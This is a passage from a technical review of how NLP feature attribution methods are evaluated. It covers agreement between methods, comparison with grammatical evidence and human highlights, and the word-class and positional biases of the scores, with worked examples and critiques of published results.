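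The methods might have agreed because their scores had become meaningless. To check, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features that could not help with predictions. On the electricity data, at least one of these features appeared in LIME's top five 11.8% of the time after normal training and 9.1% after consensus training. A random ranking would have put at least one there over 98% of the time. The scores therefore still depended on the data, but this does not show that the methods ranked the useful features correctly.

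A more likely explanation is that the model became simpler. In a linear model the slope is the same everywhere, so the gradient at the input equals the average gradient along any path. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that consensus training made the networks closer to linear. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, reduced the error of a linear fit by a similar amount but hardly improved agreement, so they concluded that linearity alone was not enough.

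That comparison uses the average absolute error of the linear fit to the logits, which weight decay can reduce just by shrinking the logits. Halving every logit would halve this error without making the model any more linear, and it would leave the correlations between gradient explanations unchanged. Dividing the error by the spread of the logits would give a fairer test.

Higher agreement after consensus training is a property of the new model. It helps people who have to pick an attribution method, because the choice matters less. But it cannot show which method was right about the original model, and the new model may make its predictions for different reasons. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) found across 24 datasets that models with identical predictive behaviour can have substantially different attributions, especially if one is linear and the other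 is based on decision trees. Agreement between the two gradient methods also stops being independent evidence once the model is trained to increase it. Agreement involving LIME and SHAP is better evidence because the training did not use them.

### Combining or explaining disagreement

Another response is to merge several methods' scores into a consensus. *WISCA* (2025) does this for tabular data with a weighted combination. The weights prevent per-example methods from outweighing methods that give each feature one score for the whole dataset. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) combines ranks, which avoids comparing raw scores on different scales.

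But when methods correctly measure different things, combining their scores may produce a result that measures none of them. Averaging the three columns for the invented review gives 0.20 for both "funny" and "acting", and 0.17 for "superb" and "brilliant". None of the three columns ranks "funny" and "acting" joint first. If the analyst adds integrated gradients, which duplicates the last column, "superb" and "brilliant" move to the top with 0.25 each. The result therefore depends on how many related methods the analyst includes.

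*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) uses a language model to generate many written explanations, splits them into individual claims and keeps the claims that a majority support. Adding more explanations makes the majority view more stable, but an error that most of them share would survive the vote. The paper also addresses the objection that the combined explanation is a single explanation, and so subject to the same theorem.

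Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, object to aggregation because it treats dependence on the method as a problem to remove, when it could be studied. They measured how much the highlighted regions of chest X-rays overlapped before and after fine-tuning, for three networks with nearly equal accuracy. With the method LayerCAM, the InceptionV3 network was the most stable, at 0.777 compared with 0.699 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 was more stable than InceptionV3, at 0.690 compared with 0.643. They want researchers to test several methods or limit their claims to the one they used, but they do not require the methods to agree.

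*GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreement between methods to how they fill in missing features and how they divide the effects of features that act together. It then searches for regions of the data where the explanations match. In the invented example, leave-one-out and the Shapley value disagree about "superb" only when "brilliant" is also present. In reviews with just one of the two words, both methods give that word a score of 1.

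An analyst can also test each set of scores against the change it is supposed to predict. The definition of faithfulness in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* requires scores to predict the effects of a specified set of changes to within a chosen tolerance. For the invented review, leave-one-out correctly predicts that deleting "superb" alone changes nothing, while the Shapley value wrongly predicts a fall of 0.5. If the analyst deletes both "superb" and "brilliant", the score falls by 1, which is the sum of the two Shapley values, whereas the two leave-one-out scores add up to 0. This disagreement is useful because it shows that the two words are redundant.

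## Comparing attributions with grammatical evidence and human highlights

To measure linguistic alignment, researchers compare one method's scores with words that a grammar rule or human annotators have marked as relevant.

### Sentences where grammar decides the next word

In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb must be "are" because "keys" is plural, even though the nearer noun, "cabinet", is singular. To test an attribution method, an analyst gives a language model the five words before the verb, marks "keys" as the evidence, and computes attribution scores for the prediction "are".

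Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, use three measures of how well the scores find the marked token. Let $s_i$ be the score of token $i$, let $e_i$ be 1 for marked tokens and 0 for the others, and let $r$ be the rank of the highest-ranked marked token. Then

$$\text{dot product} = \sum_i s_i e_i \qquad \text{probes needed} = r - 1 \qquad \text{reciprocal rank} = \frac{1}{r}$$

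The dot product is the sum of the scores on the marked tokens. It depends on the scale of the scores, so the analyst should normalise them first. "Probes needed" is the number of unmarked tokens ranked above the first marked token. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the reciprocal of the first marked token's rank, averaged over many sentences.

Here are two sets of invented scores for the example:

| Token | Target: "are" | Target: "are" rather than "is" |
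|---|---:|---:|
| The | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **keys** | **0.30** | **0.55** |
| to | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| the | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| cabinet | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| *Dot product* | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| *Probes needed* | 1 | 0 |
| *Reciprocal rank* | 0.5 | 1 |

Reciprocal rank can be high by chance in short texts. With one marked token among $n$, random scores have an average reciprocal rank of $(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n)/n$, which is 0.75 for two tokens and 0.46 for five. The 0.5 in the middle column is therefore barely better than chance.

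Probes needed and MRR can also rank methods differently. A method that ranks the marked token first in one sentence and fifth in another needs 2 probes on average and has an MRR of 0.6. A method that ranks it second both times needs only 1 probe but has a lower MRR of 0.5.

### Explaining one word against another

The scores in the right-hand column explain a contrastive target, which is the difference between the model's outputs for two candidate words. A language model chooses "are" from its whole vocabulary, and much of the evidence for "are" only shows that a verb should come next, so it supports "is" equally well. If "cabinet" adds 0.9 to the logit of "are" and 0.8 to the logit of "is", its contrastive score is 0.1.

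For gradient × input and leave-one-out, the contrastive score of a token is simply its score for the target word $t$ minus its score for the alternative $f$:

$$s_i(t \text{ rather than } f) = s_i(t) - s_i(f)$$

Gradient norms do not work this way, because the analyst has to subtract the gradients before taking the norm. Logits and log probabilities give the same result here, since the difference between two log probabilities equals the difference between the two logits.

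Yin and Neubig illustrate the effect with GPT-2, which continues the text "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary gradient × input usually gives the highest score to the last token before the prediction. The contrastive explanations attribute the choice of "barking" over "crying" to "dog", and the choice of "barking" over "walking" to "stop".

For a larger test, they used BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other differs just enough to break a rule. They wrote rules to mark the deciding word for five grammatical phenomena and computed scores for GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion). The table gives the MRR of gradient × input on GPT-2 for some of the sentence types. Distance is the average number of tokens from the marked word to the predicted one.

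| Example | Distance | Random scores | Ordinary target | Contrastive target |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Phillip was lifting **this** *mouse* | 1.00 | 0.437 | 0.984 | 0.507 |
| **Jeffrey** *hasn't* criticized Donald | 1.13 | 0.853 | 0.944 | 0.889 |
| Tracy praises **those** lucky *guys* | 2.05 | 0.406 | 0.354 | 0.482 |
| **Katherine** can't help *herself* | 2.94 | 0.718 | 0.468 | 0.791 |
| A **sketch** of lights *doesn't* appear | 3.94 | 0.494 | 0.369 | 0.631 |

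Yin and Neubig conclude that contrastive explanations align better with grammatical evidence overall, especially when the evidence is far from the target. With the contrastive target, gradient × input beat random scores on all 11 sentence types. With the ordinary target, it did so only on the four in which the marked word was on average no more than 1.13 tokens away.

The 0.984 for "this mouse" is poor evidence that the method found the grammatical cue, because a method that always credited the last token would do just as well. The advantage over random scores also depended on the model. On GPT-Neo, contrastive gradient × input beat random scores on only five of the 11 types.

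Some of the words marked as grammatical evidence are questionable. In "Even these trucks have often slowed", replacing "often" with "ever" would be ungrammatical, and Yin and Neubig mark "even" as the evidence. But "ever" would be just as unacceptable without "even". The sentence lacks a word such as "not" that would permit "ever", and attribution methods cannot score an absent word.

Yin and Neubig also tested whether contrastive explanations help people. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw a text and two candidate words and guessed which one GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient × input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. With about 800 answers per condition, the contrastive version led to only 13 more correct answers than the ordinary one.

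### Testing against the model's own mistakes

When a model predicts the wrong verb, the correct subject is unlikely to be the reason, so the test in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (Ding and Koehn, 2021) takes the model's prediction into account. Cues are nouns with the same grammatical number as the correct verb, and attractors are nouns with the other number. An explanation passes if the highest-scoring cue scores above the highest-scoring attractor when the model predicts the correct number, and below it when the model predicts the wrong number.

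They isolated the choice of number by replacing the model's last layer with a small classifier that predicts only *singular* or *plural*. A contrastive target serves a similar purpose but leaves the model unchanged.

The next table compares their test with the stability of the scores, measured as the average Pearson correlation between scores before and after replacing nouns with others of the same kind. It covers synthetic sentences for which the model predicted the correct number.

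| Model | Method | Share of tests passed | Stability |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| LSTM | Gradient × input | 0.371 | 0.532 |
| LSTM | SmoothGrad | 0.951 | 0.481 |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients | 0.941 | 0.736 |
| Transformer | Gradient × input | 0.785 | 0.367 |
| Transformer | SmoothGrad | 0.879 | 0.604 |
| Transformer | Integrated gradients | 0.786 | 0.521 |

Random scores pass half of these tests. On the LSTM, gradient × input passed fewer than half and SmoothGrad passed 95%, yet gradient × input gave more stable scores. Ding and Koehn treat stability as a test of faithfulness and conclude that an explanation is trustworthy only if it does well on both stability and these tests. But stable scores can still be wrong, so the table shows only that alignment and stability are separate properties.

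In one of Ding and Koehn's natural sentences, the text before the verb contains "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery". A small Transformer correctly predicted a singular verb, but all three methods gave the highest score to "recovery" instead of the subject, "fact". Ding and Koehn's test accepts this because "recovery" is also singular. A rule that marks only the subject would reject it, which would be a mistake if the model relied on the nearest noun.

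### Words that annotators highlighted

For classification, researchers usually use human highlights as the standard. Suppose annotators mark "acting" and "superb" as the reasons why the worked sentence is positive. The analyst goes down the ranking and calculates precision (the share of the words so far that annotators marked) and recall (the share of all marked words found so far). Average precision combines them. With $P_i$ and $R_i$ for precision and recall after $i$ words, it is

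$$\text{AP} = \sum_i (R_i - R_{i-1})\,P_i$$

Recall rises only at marked words, so average precision is the mean of the precision values at those words. By magnitude, G ranks "superb" first and "acting" third, while P ranks them first and fourth:

$$\text{AP}_G = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac11 + \tfrac23\right) = 0.83 \qquad \text{AP}_P = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac11 + \tfrac24\right) = 0.75$$

Random rankings of these eight words would average 0.43. Both methods lose points because they rank "dragged" above "acting", even though "dragged" counts against the label that the annotators were justifying. Ranking by signed score puts "superb" and "acting" first and second in both columns and gives both methods a perfect 1, so G's apparent advantage comes entirely from ignoring the signs.

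Token F1 compares the top-k set with the marked words and combines precision and recall into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

With tokens ranked by magnitude and $k = 3$, G selects both marked words and scores 0.8, while P selects only "superb" and scores 0.4. Both methods score 0.5 at $k = 2$ and 0.67 at $k = 4$.

*ERASER* also has a stricter F1 for whole phrases. A predicted phrase counts as correct if the words it shares with a human highlight make up more than half of all the words in either. On film reviews, one model that learned to select evidence without human highlights found some of the right words but seldom the right phrases, with a token F1 of 0.322 and a phrase F1 of 0.012.

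For methods that score every token, *ERASER* reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision approximates. Its results on four more datasets show why these figures should be compared with a chance level and how much they can differ from comprehensiveness. The datasets are Evidence Inference (reports on medical trials), BoolQ (yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages), CoS-E (commonsense questions) and e-SNLI (sentence pairs for natural language inference).

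| Dataset | Match with highlights: attention | LIME | Random | Comprehensiveness: attention | LIME | Random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Evidence Inference | 0.506 | 0.014 | 0.014 | −0.002 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| BoolQ | 0.525 | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| CoS-E | 0.606 | 0.544 | 0.594 | 0.080 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.357 | 0.105 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

Attention's best figure is 0.606 on CoS-E, but random scores reach 0.594 there because annotators highlighted a large share of the text in these short questions. Correcting for chance in the same way as for feature agreement reduces the 0.606 to only 0.03. The same correction changes attention's lower figure on Evidence Inference from 0.506 to 0.50.

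On Evidence Inference, attention matched the human evidence far better than LIME did, but deleting the tokens with the most attention did not lower the model's confidence. The model was an LSTM with an F1 of only 0.429, so it may have made little use of the evidence. Across *ERASER*'s seven datasets, the method that best matched human highlights also had the highest comprehensiveness on only two, FEVER and e-SNLI.

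Some of the mismatch comes from the annotation. Annotators often disagree about which words matter. In *ERASER*, their agreement ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 depending on the dataset, measured with Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Many of the original highlights also include enough evidence to justify the label but not all of it, so a method loses precision when it marks valid evidence that the annotators didn't highlight.

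Instructions to annotators also affect how well attributions match human highlights. In e-SNLI, annotators could highlight words only in the second sentence when the correct label was *neutral*. But a model has to compare both sentences to see that the second neither follows from nor contradicts the first. An attribution that credits words in the first sentence may therefore be faithful, yet each of those words counts as an error.

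In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) compared nine configurations of attribution methods on e-SNLI, film reviews and tweets. They measured alignment with human highlights using mean average precision, and faithfulness by masking more and more of the top-scoring tokens and recording how quickly the model's performance fell. Alignment was highest for BERT, but with seven of the nine configurations, faithfulness was highest for a simple convolutional network. They concluded that alignment and faithfulness are separate properties.

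Their alignment scores use attributions for the correct label, even when the model predicted another one. This suits a comparison with highlights, because annotators justified the correct label. But an analyst who wants to know why the model made its mistakes should report the misclassified examples separately and explain the predicted class.

Sun and colleagues found a similar conflict on BERT and BART. Explanations that score pairs of words or phrases matched human highlights better than single-token scores did, but the single-token scores had higher comprehensiveness.

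### Correct predictions for reasons nobody marked

The mark on "keys" shows which word determines the verb's form in English, but a model might predict "are" because it tends to predict that word in general. A faithful explanation could then score badly on alignment.

The marks may also leave out legitimate evidence. To choose "are", a model has to identify "keys" rather than "cabinet" as the subject, and "to" helps with that. A method that gives "to" some credit scores lower even if the model used the word as a linguist would.

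Swapping the marked word is a simple way to check whether the model depends on it. The analyst changes "keys" to "key" and watches the model's preference for "are" over "is". Here are invented results for two models, as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is":

| Text before the verb | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| The keys to the cabinet | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| The key to the cabinet | −1.5 | 0.4 |
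| The keys to the cabinets | 2.3 | 2.5 |

Both models correctly prefer "are" after the original text. In model A, making "keys" singular shifts the preference by 3.5, while making "cabinet" plural shifts it by only 0.3. In model B the shifts are 0.1 and 2.0, so the model hardly uses the subject's grammatical number. An attribution that ranks "keys" first would get a perfect reciprocal rank for both models but would probably be misleading for model B.

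The swap, unlike deletion, leaves normal English before the verb. But it tests only the effect of the noun's number, while an attribution score may also include effects of the noun's meaning. The contrastive target removes much of this difference because "are" and "is" have the same meaning. Repeating the test with other nouns makes the result less dependent on the peculiarities of one word.

*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) uses the same comparison of verb probabilities to study agreement attraction, in which the verb agrees with a nearer noun instead of its subject. It tests Pythia language models on sentences with and without a phrase between the subject and the verb. If a model prefers "are" after "The keys" but "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", the added phrase caused the error, and a faithful explanation should attribute the error to that phrase.

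Researchers can also intervene inside the model. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) multiplies the activations of several attention heads in Pythia 1B by a constant. On BLiMP, this improved subject-verb agreement only in sentence types with a distracting noun between the subject and the verb. Those heads may do little in simple sentences, or such sentences may have left less room for improvement. Either way, a good alignment score on short sentences is weak evidence about harder ones.

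### Recent work on decoder models

Contrastive targets have since become common for decoder models, which generate text one token at a time. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) use them in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* to test attribution methods on subject-verb agreement with GPT-2 and LLaMA-3, as well as BERT. They built a dataset of natural sentences because existing datasets often consist of short, artificial templates.

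One measure is the share of the total positive score that falls on the subject. It can make an explanation look much better than a dot product does. If the subject "keys" scores 0.4, "to" 0.1 and "cabinet" −0.3, with zeros elsewhere, "keys" has 80% of the positive score but only 50% of the total magnitude.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies contrastive targets to failures on realistic benchmarks to explain why a model preferred a particular wrong token to a plausible alternative. The analyst has to choose this alternative, whereas grammar determines it in the agreement test. As the example with "crying" and "walking" showed, changing the alternative can change which word ranks highest, so an attribution may disagree with human highlights because of the alternative chosen.

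Attributions for generated text can also align poorly with human highlights even when they are correct. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) discusses a hallucinated word that does not appear in the source document. An attribution method can correctly give high scores to the tokens the model had just generated, because those tokens helped to predict the word. If annotators had marked evidence only in the source document, this correct explanation would have an alignment score near zero.

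The standard can also take the model's output into account. In *SyntaxShap*, Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024) examined sentences with a negation that the model's predicted next word ignored. They expected a good attribution to rank "not" as unimportant in these sentences, even though most people would consider it crucial to the meaning. This expectation can still be too strict, since "not" may lower the predicted word's probability without changing which word is most likely.

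They conclude from experiments with GPT-2 and Mistral 7B that faithful explanations do not necessarily match human expectations. However, the way they measure faithfulness makes the evidence hard to interpret. They keep the top-scoring half of the words and compare the probabilities of the model's ten most likely predictions with the original ones. By this measure, both leave-one-out and a sampled version of Shapley values did worse than random scores on all three datasets with Mistral 7B.

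Attributions can also be both faithful and aligned with human highlights. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) cites a 2024 study of large language models in which attributions were more faithful than the models' own written explanations and closer to human highlights. The paper itself studies how sufficient human highlights are for masked models and for decoders. If a model cannot reproduce its prediction from the highlighted words alone, it probably used other words too, and a faithful attribution should include them.

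*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) compares attributions with known model behaviour rather than with human highlights. It uses four scenarios in which the researchers know in advance whether and how the model uses the text it receives.

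## Checking for preferences for word classes and positions

An analyst can check whether an attribution method tends to favour certain word classes, such as nouns or punctuation, or certain positions, such as the start of the text. This check does not require grammar rules or human highlights to mark the relevant words in each sentence.

### The share of score on content words

The simplest check is to measure the share of total attribution magnitude that falls on content words. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) distinguishes these from function words based on Universal Dependencies, a scheme for labelling grammar across languages. Function words belong to closed classes, which rarely gain new members, such as determiners, prepositions and conjunctions. Content words are the rest, including nouns, verbs, adjectives and numerals.

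The content words in the worked sentence are "acting", "superb", "plot" and "dragged". Their share is 0.90 in G and 0.71 in P. Since they make up half the tokens, the chance level is 0.5. In a text where 70% of the tokens were content words, P's 0.71 would be about chance level, so the share is hard to interpret without knowing the proportion of content words in the text.

P's share is lower mainly because of "but", which has 0.20 of the total. Without that word, the shares would be 0.94 and 0.89. The classifier may well use "but", because it introduces the complaint. The analyst can check by replacing it with "and", which leaves a natural sentence, and seeing whether the probability of *positive* changes.

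Large language models can also depend on function words. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Removing stop words (very common words such as "the" and "and") from the questions lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 0.430 to 0.365. Removing only articles lowered it to 0.415. Some of the loss may come from the unnatural text that deletion leaves, but accuracy still fell to 0.403 when GPT-4o removed only the stop words and punctuation that it judged irrelevant to the meaning.

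*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) replaced function words with neutral tokens and found that the damage varied greatly between architectures. A content-word share that is normal for one model may therefore be a warning sign for another.

Scores for punctuation are also hard to interpret because a model can use a full stop to store information about other words. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) set the values of nearly all tokens in GPT-2's later layers to zero, keeping those of full stops and question marks, and the model still answered questions well. DeepSeek and Gemma models relied on punctuation in fewer layers. When a full stop stores information this way, scores for an internal layer could correctly credit it, but scores for the input should mostly credit the words the information came from.

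### Which words six methods select

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), who also proposed the revised threshold for the dynamic rule, compared the word classes that different methods select. They fine-tuned DistilBERT on e-SNLI with ten seeds and kept the model whose attributions varied least. They then took the four highest-scoring tokens from each of six methods for each of 9,842 test examples.

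The methods fell into two groups. The percentages below are worked out from the paper's test statistics.

| Method | Stop words in the top four | Punctuation in the top four |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gradient × input | 40% | 11% |
| Integrated gradients, without multiplying by the input | 38% | 9% |
| Integrated gradients × input | 34% | 10% |
| Partition SHAP | 21% | 3% |
| LIME | 20% | 4% |
| Vanilla gradient | 14% | 1% |
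| *Human highlights* | 20% | 1% |

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens used chi-square tests to check whether two sets of counts differ by more than chance would explain. They tested stop words, punctuation and the five parts of speech that annotators highlighted most. Of 36 comparisons between the first three methods and the other four rows, 25 were significant, but no comparison within either group was.

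However, the published statistics are exactly what the tests give if each percentage is entered as a count out of 100 tokens, whereas each method selected about 39,000. With the real counts, even the difference between vanilla gradients (14%) and LIME (20%) would be far larger than chance could explain. The table still shows the two groups, but the tests do not show that the methods within a group share the same preferences.

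The paper argues that the punctuation must come from the methods and not from the model, because nearly every example consists of two sentences ending in full stops, which carry no information about the label. It suggests that a method may find roughly where the evidence is without finding the exact word. A simpler possibility is that the three methods in the first group have no preference for punctuation and only fail to avoid it. Two full stops in an average of 24.4 tokens make up 8% of the input, so picking tokens at random would select almost as much punctuation as these methods did.

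The paper's most striking example concerns phrases made up of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships", from which Partition SHAP, LIME, vanilla gradient and gradient × input had each selected at least one word. Vanilla gradient selected the noun in 1,951 of 1,963 phrases. In 899 of those 1,951 (46%), gradient × input selected the determiner. The two methods therefore often disagree about the word while agreeing on the phrase. But choosing between the two words at random would also select the determiner half the time, so the 46% figure shows that gradient × input has no preference between determiners and nouns.

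The split may be partly due to how each method reduces embedding coordinates to one number. Vanilla gradient selected the same number of tokens whether or not the dynamic rule excluded negative scores, which implies that it had no negative scores and used a norm or absolute values. The three methods in the first group are also gradient methods, but they produce negative scores, so positive and negative coordinates could cancel.

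Results for generative models fit this explanation. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* used norms for both the plain gradient and gradient × input. In GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama 2, prepositions had the lowest average scores, and the other function words scored only slightly higher. The models and the task differ from those in the e-SNLI study, though, so a direct test would have to apply both reductions to the same DistilBERT model.

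### Agreement on phrases instead of tokens

If one method selects "the" and another selects "ships", a token-level comparison counts this as a disagreement, even though both words are in the same phrase. In one example with 13 tokens, 12 were in at least one method's top four, but most methods had selected a word from each of the phrases "are standing" and "are unloading". Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens therefore used an automatic parser to split the sentences into short, non-overlapping phrases and counted a phrase as selected if it contained any selected token.

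They measured agreement with a score called Agreement@k. The relevance of a token $w$ is the share of the $m$ methods that selected it:

$$r(w) = \frac{\text{number of methods that selected } w}{m}$$

Agreement@k is the average relevance of all tokens that at least one method selected. With two methods, a shared token has a relevance of 1 and any other selected token has 0.5, so the score cannot fall below 0.5. It is a rescaled version of Jaccard similarity $J$:

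$$\text{Agreement@}k = \frac{1+J}{2}$$

In the worked sentence with $k = 3$, G and P together select four words and share two, so Agreement@k is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0.75. A score of 0.6 corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of only 0.2, but a reader used to feature agreement, where 0 means no overlap, could easily mistake it for substantial agreement.

With the original dynamic rule, average agreement over all pairs of methods was 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for phrases. Phrases are easier to agree on by chance because there are fewer of them, with 15.3 per example compared with 24.4 tokens. The paper estimated chance agreement by shuffling lists in which 16% of tokens or 23% of phrases were selected, the proportions for a fixed $k$ of 4, and got 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for phrases. The gain over chance was therefore larger for phrases, and the paper concluded that methods agree better on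 phrases than on tokens.

But the observed scores came from the dynamic rule, which selects more than four tokens. With integrated gradients (without multiplying by the input), it selected words from 6.9 phrases on average, compared with 3.7 for a fixed $k$ of 4. Later in the same paper, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens compared each method with a shuffled copy of its own scores under the dynamic rule. These baselines ranged from 0.56 to 0.60 for tokens and from 0.64 to 0.69 for phrases. Using their averages changes the result:

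| | Tokens | Phrases |
|---|---:|---:|
| Observed agreement, dynamic k | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Chance level for a fixed k of 4 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| *Gain over that level* | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Average of the shuffled copies, dynamic k | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| *Gain over that level* | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Measured against the baseline that matches the rule, the advantage of phrases disappears.

Under the revised threshold, the result depends on which methods are compared. Agreement between Partition SHAP and LIME was 0.81 for tokens and 0.83 for phrases, with shuffled baselines of 0.55 and 0.60. Correcting for chance in the same way as for feature agreement gives about 0.58 for both. For gradient × input, the highest corrected agreement with any other method rose from 0.07 for tokens to about 0.13 for phrases, as expected if it often picks the other word in the same phrase. This increase is small enough that rounding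 in the published figures makes it uncertain.

Whether phrases are the right unit also depends on the task. According to the paper, choosing a modifier instead of the main word matters more in some tasks than in natural language inference. For a sentiment classifier, two methods that highlight different words in "no plot" give the reader different explanations.

### Measuring where the scores fall

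Position is harder to examine than word class because the two are linked in ordinary text. English sentences often start with a determiner and nearly always end with punctuation, so a method that favoured the last token would also seem to favour full stops.

One summary of position is the centre of mass, which *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* defines as the average distance from the last word, weighted by score:

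$$\text{CoM} = \frac{\sum_i d_i a_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of words after word $i$, and $a_i$ is the magnitude of the word's score. The centre of mass is 3.4 for G and 2.8 for P, while equal scores would give 3.5. P's scores lie slightly later because of "but" and "dragged". Only an average over many texts can reveal a preference for a position, because the scores in a single sentence may just reflect where its important words are.

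The centre of mass can also miss a strong preference. In an eight-word text, a method that gave half the score to the first word and half to the last would have a centre of mass of 3.5, the same as equal scores. The paper found peaks at both ends of the text when it explained next-word predictions of language models with one to two billion parameters. It therefore also reports the weighted standard deviation of the scores around the centre, which in the eight-word example is 3.5 for the two-peaked method and 2.3 for equal scores.

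In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) separated the effect of a word from the effect of its position. They moved a ten-word window through each text one word at a time, so every word appeared once in each of the ten positions. They scored the words in GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama 3 with layer conductance, which extends integrated gradients to the layers inside a model. Averaging the scores over words gives the effect of position, and averaging them over positions gives the effect of the word.

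In early layers, the last two positions had about 30% to 40% of the total score, compared with 20% if position made no difference. In the final layer, almost the entire score fell on the last word. Function words also lost more of their score than content words did when they were far from the prediction. The share of the score on content words would therefore be lower if measured only at the end of a text than if averaged over all positions.

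### Explaining models trained on random labels

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, removed the link between words and positions by generating random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so that neither the words nor their order contained information about the class. One dataset mixed the tokens "table", "the" and the full stop. Another mixed full stops and commas, and a third shuffled a fixed set of punctuation marks, each appearing once per sequence.

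They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of BERT, on 8,000 sequences from each dataset, with ten random seeds. On the 1,000 test sequences, the models performed at chance level, as they had to. The researchers then applied the six attribution methods from the e-SNLI study and recorded the position and type of the highest-scoring token in each sequence. A method with no preferences should give each position and each type the highest score equally often.

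They compared these distributions using the Jensen-Shannon distance $d$, which is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence and also runs from 0 to 1. Let $P_a^{(s)}$ be the distribution for method $a$ and seed $s$, let $P_a$ be the distribution for all seeds together, and let $U$ be the uniform distribution. The three measures are

$$\text{Bias-cons}_a = \operatorname*{mean}_{s<s'}\, d\big(P_a^{(s)}, P_a^{(s')}\big)$$

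$$\text{Bias-agg}_a = d(P_a, U) \qquad \text{Bias-attr}_a = \operatorname*{mean}_{a' \neq a}\, d(P_a, P_{a'})$$

Bias-cons measures how much a method's preferences change between seeds, so a low value means they are consistent. Bias-agg is the distance from having no preference, and Bias-attr is the average distance from the other five methods.

If a method put 75% of its top tokens in one position and spread the rest evenly over the other 19, its Bias-agg for position would be 0.65. If it always picked the same position, the value would be 0.92. For token type in the dataset of full stops and commas, the highest possible value is 0.56 because there are only two types, so values for position and type are not comparable. With this many test sequences, completely random picks would score about 0.02 on Bias-agg and 0.08 on Bias-cons for position, rather than exactly 0.

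The next table shows Bias-agg averaged over the six methods.

| Dataset | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Type, BERT | Type, ModernBERT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "table", "the" and full stops | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Full stops and commas | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Shuffled punctuation marks | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

ModernBERT had lower positional bias than BERT in 13 of 18 combinations of dataset and method, while BERT had lower token-type bias in 15 of 18. Average Bias-cons, which measures consistency between seeds, was also lower for ModernBERT on position (0.21 compared with 0.26) and for BERT on token type (0.19 compared with 0.23).

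Kamp, Bakker and Blok call this a trade-off between the two kinds of bias, but two models are too few to establish one. Any two models that differ on both measures have a good chance of ranking in opposite order on them. BERT and ModernBERT also differ in size, training data and the way they encode position, so the experiment does not show which difference was responsible for the result.

Vanilla gradient had the strongest positional preference in most cases, but its kind of bias changed with the data, even for a single model. With ModernBERT on full stops and commas, its Bias-agg was 0.66, much of it from the first position. With the same model on the shuffled punctuation marks, its positional bias was only 0.05, but its bias for token type was 0.56.

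### Whether the odd method out is the biased one

Kamp, Bakker and Blok also tested the idea that a method that disagrees with the majority is probably the one at fault. For each of the six combinations of model and dataset, they checked whether the method with the highest Bias-attr also had the highest Bias-agg. It did in all six cases for position and in four of six for token type. If the two measures were unrelated, one would expect a single match in six.

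But the measures are related by construction. When most methods have only mild preferences, their distributions are close to uniform, so a method that is far from them is also far from uniform. This would not hold if most methods shared a bias. Suppose five methods always picked the first token and a sixth picked every position equally often. The sixth would have a Bias-agg of 0 and a Bias-attr of 0.92, while the others would have a Bias-agg of 0.92 and a Bias-attr of 0.18.

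In the experiment with ModernBERT on full stops and commas, LIME had the lowest positional bias of the six methods, at 0.07. It also had the second-highest Bias-attr, at 0.31, because the other methods had stronger preferences. Discarding the two methods with the highest Bias-attr would therefore have removed the one with the lowest positional bias.

### Sentences with three causal signals

Kamp, Bakker and Blok then trained the same two models on natural text, to recognise whether a text described causes and effects. Each text had three sentences, all causal or all non-causal, and every set of three appeared in all six orders. Both models reached an F1 above 0.98.

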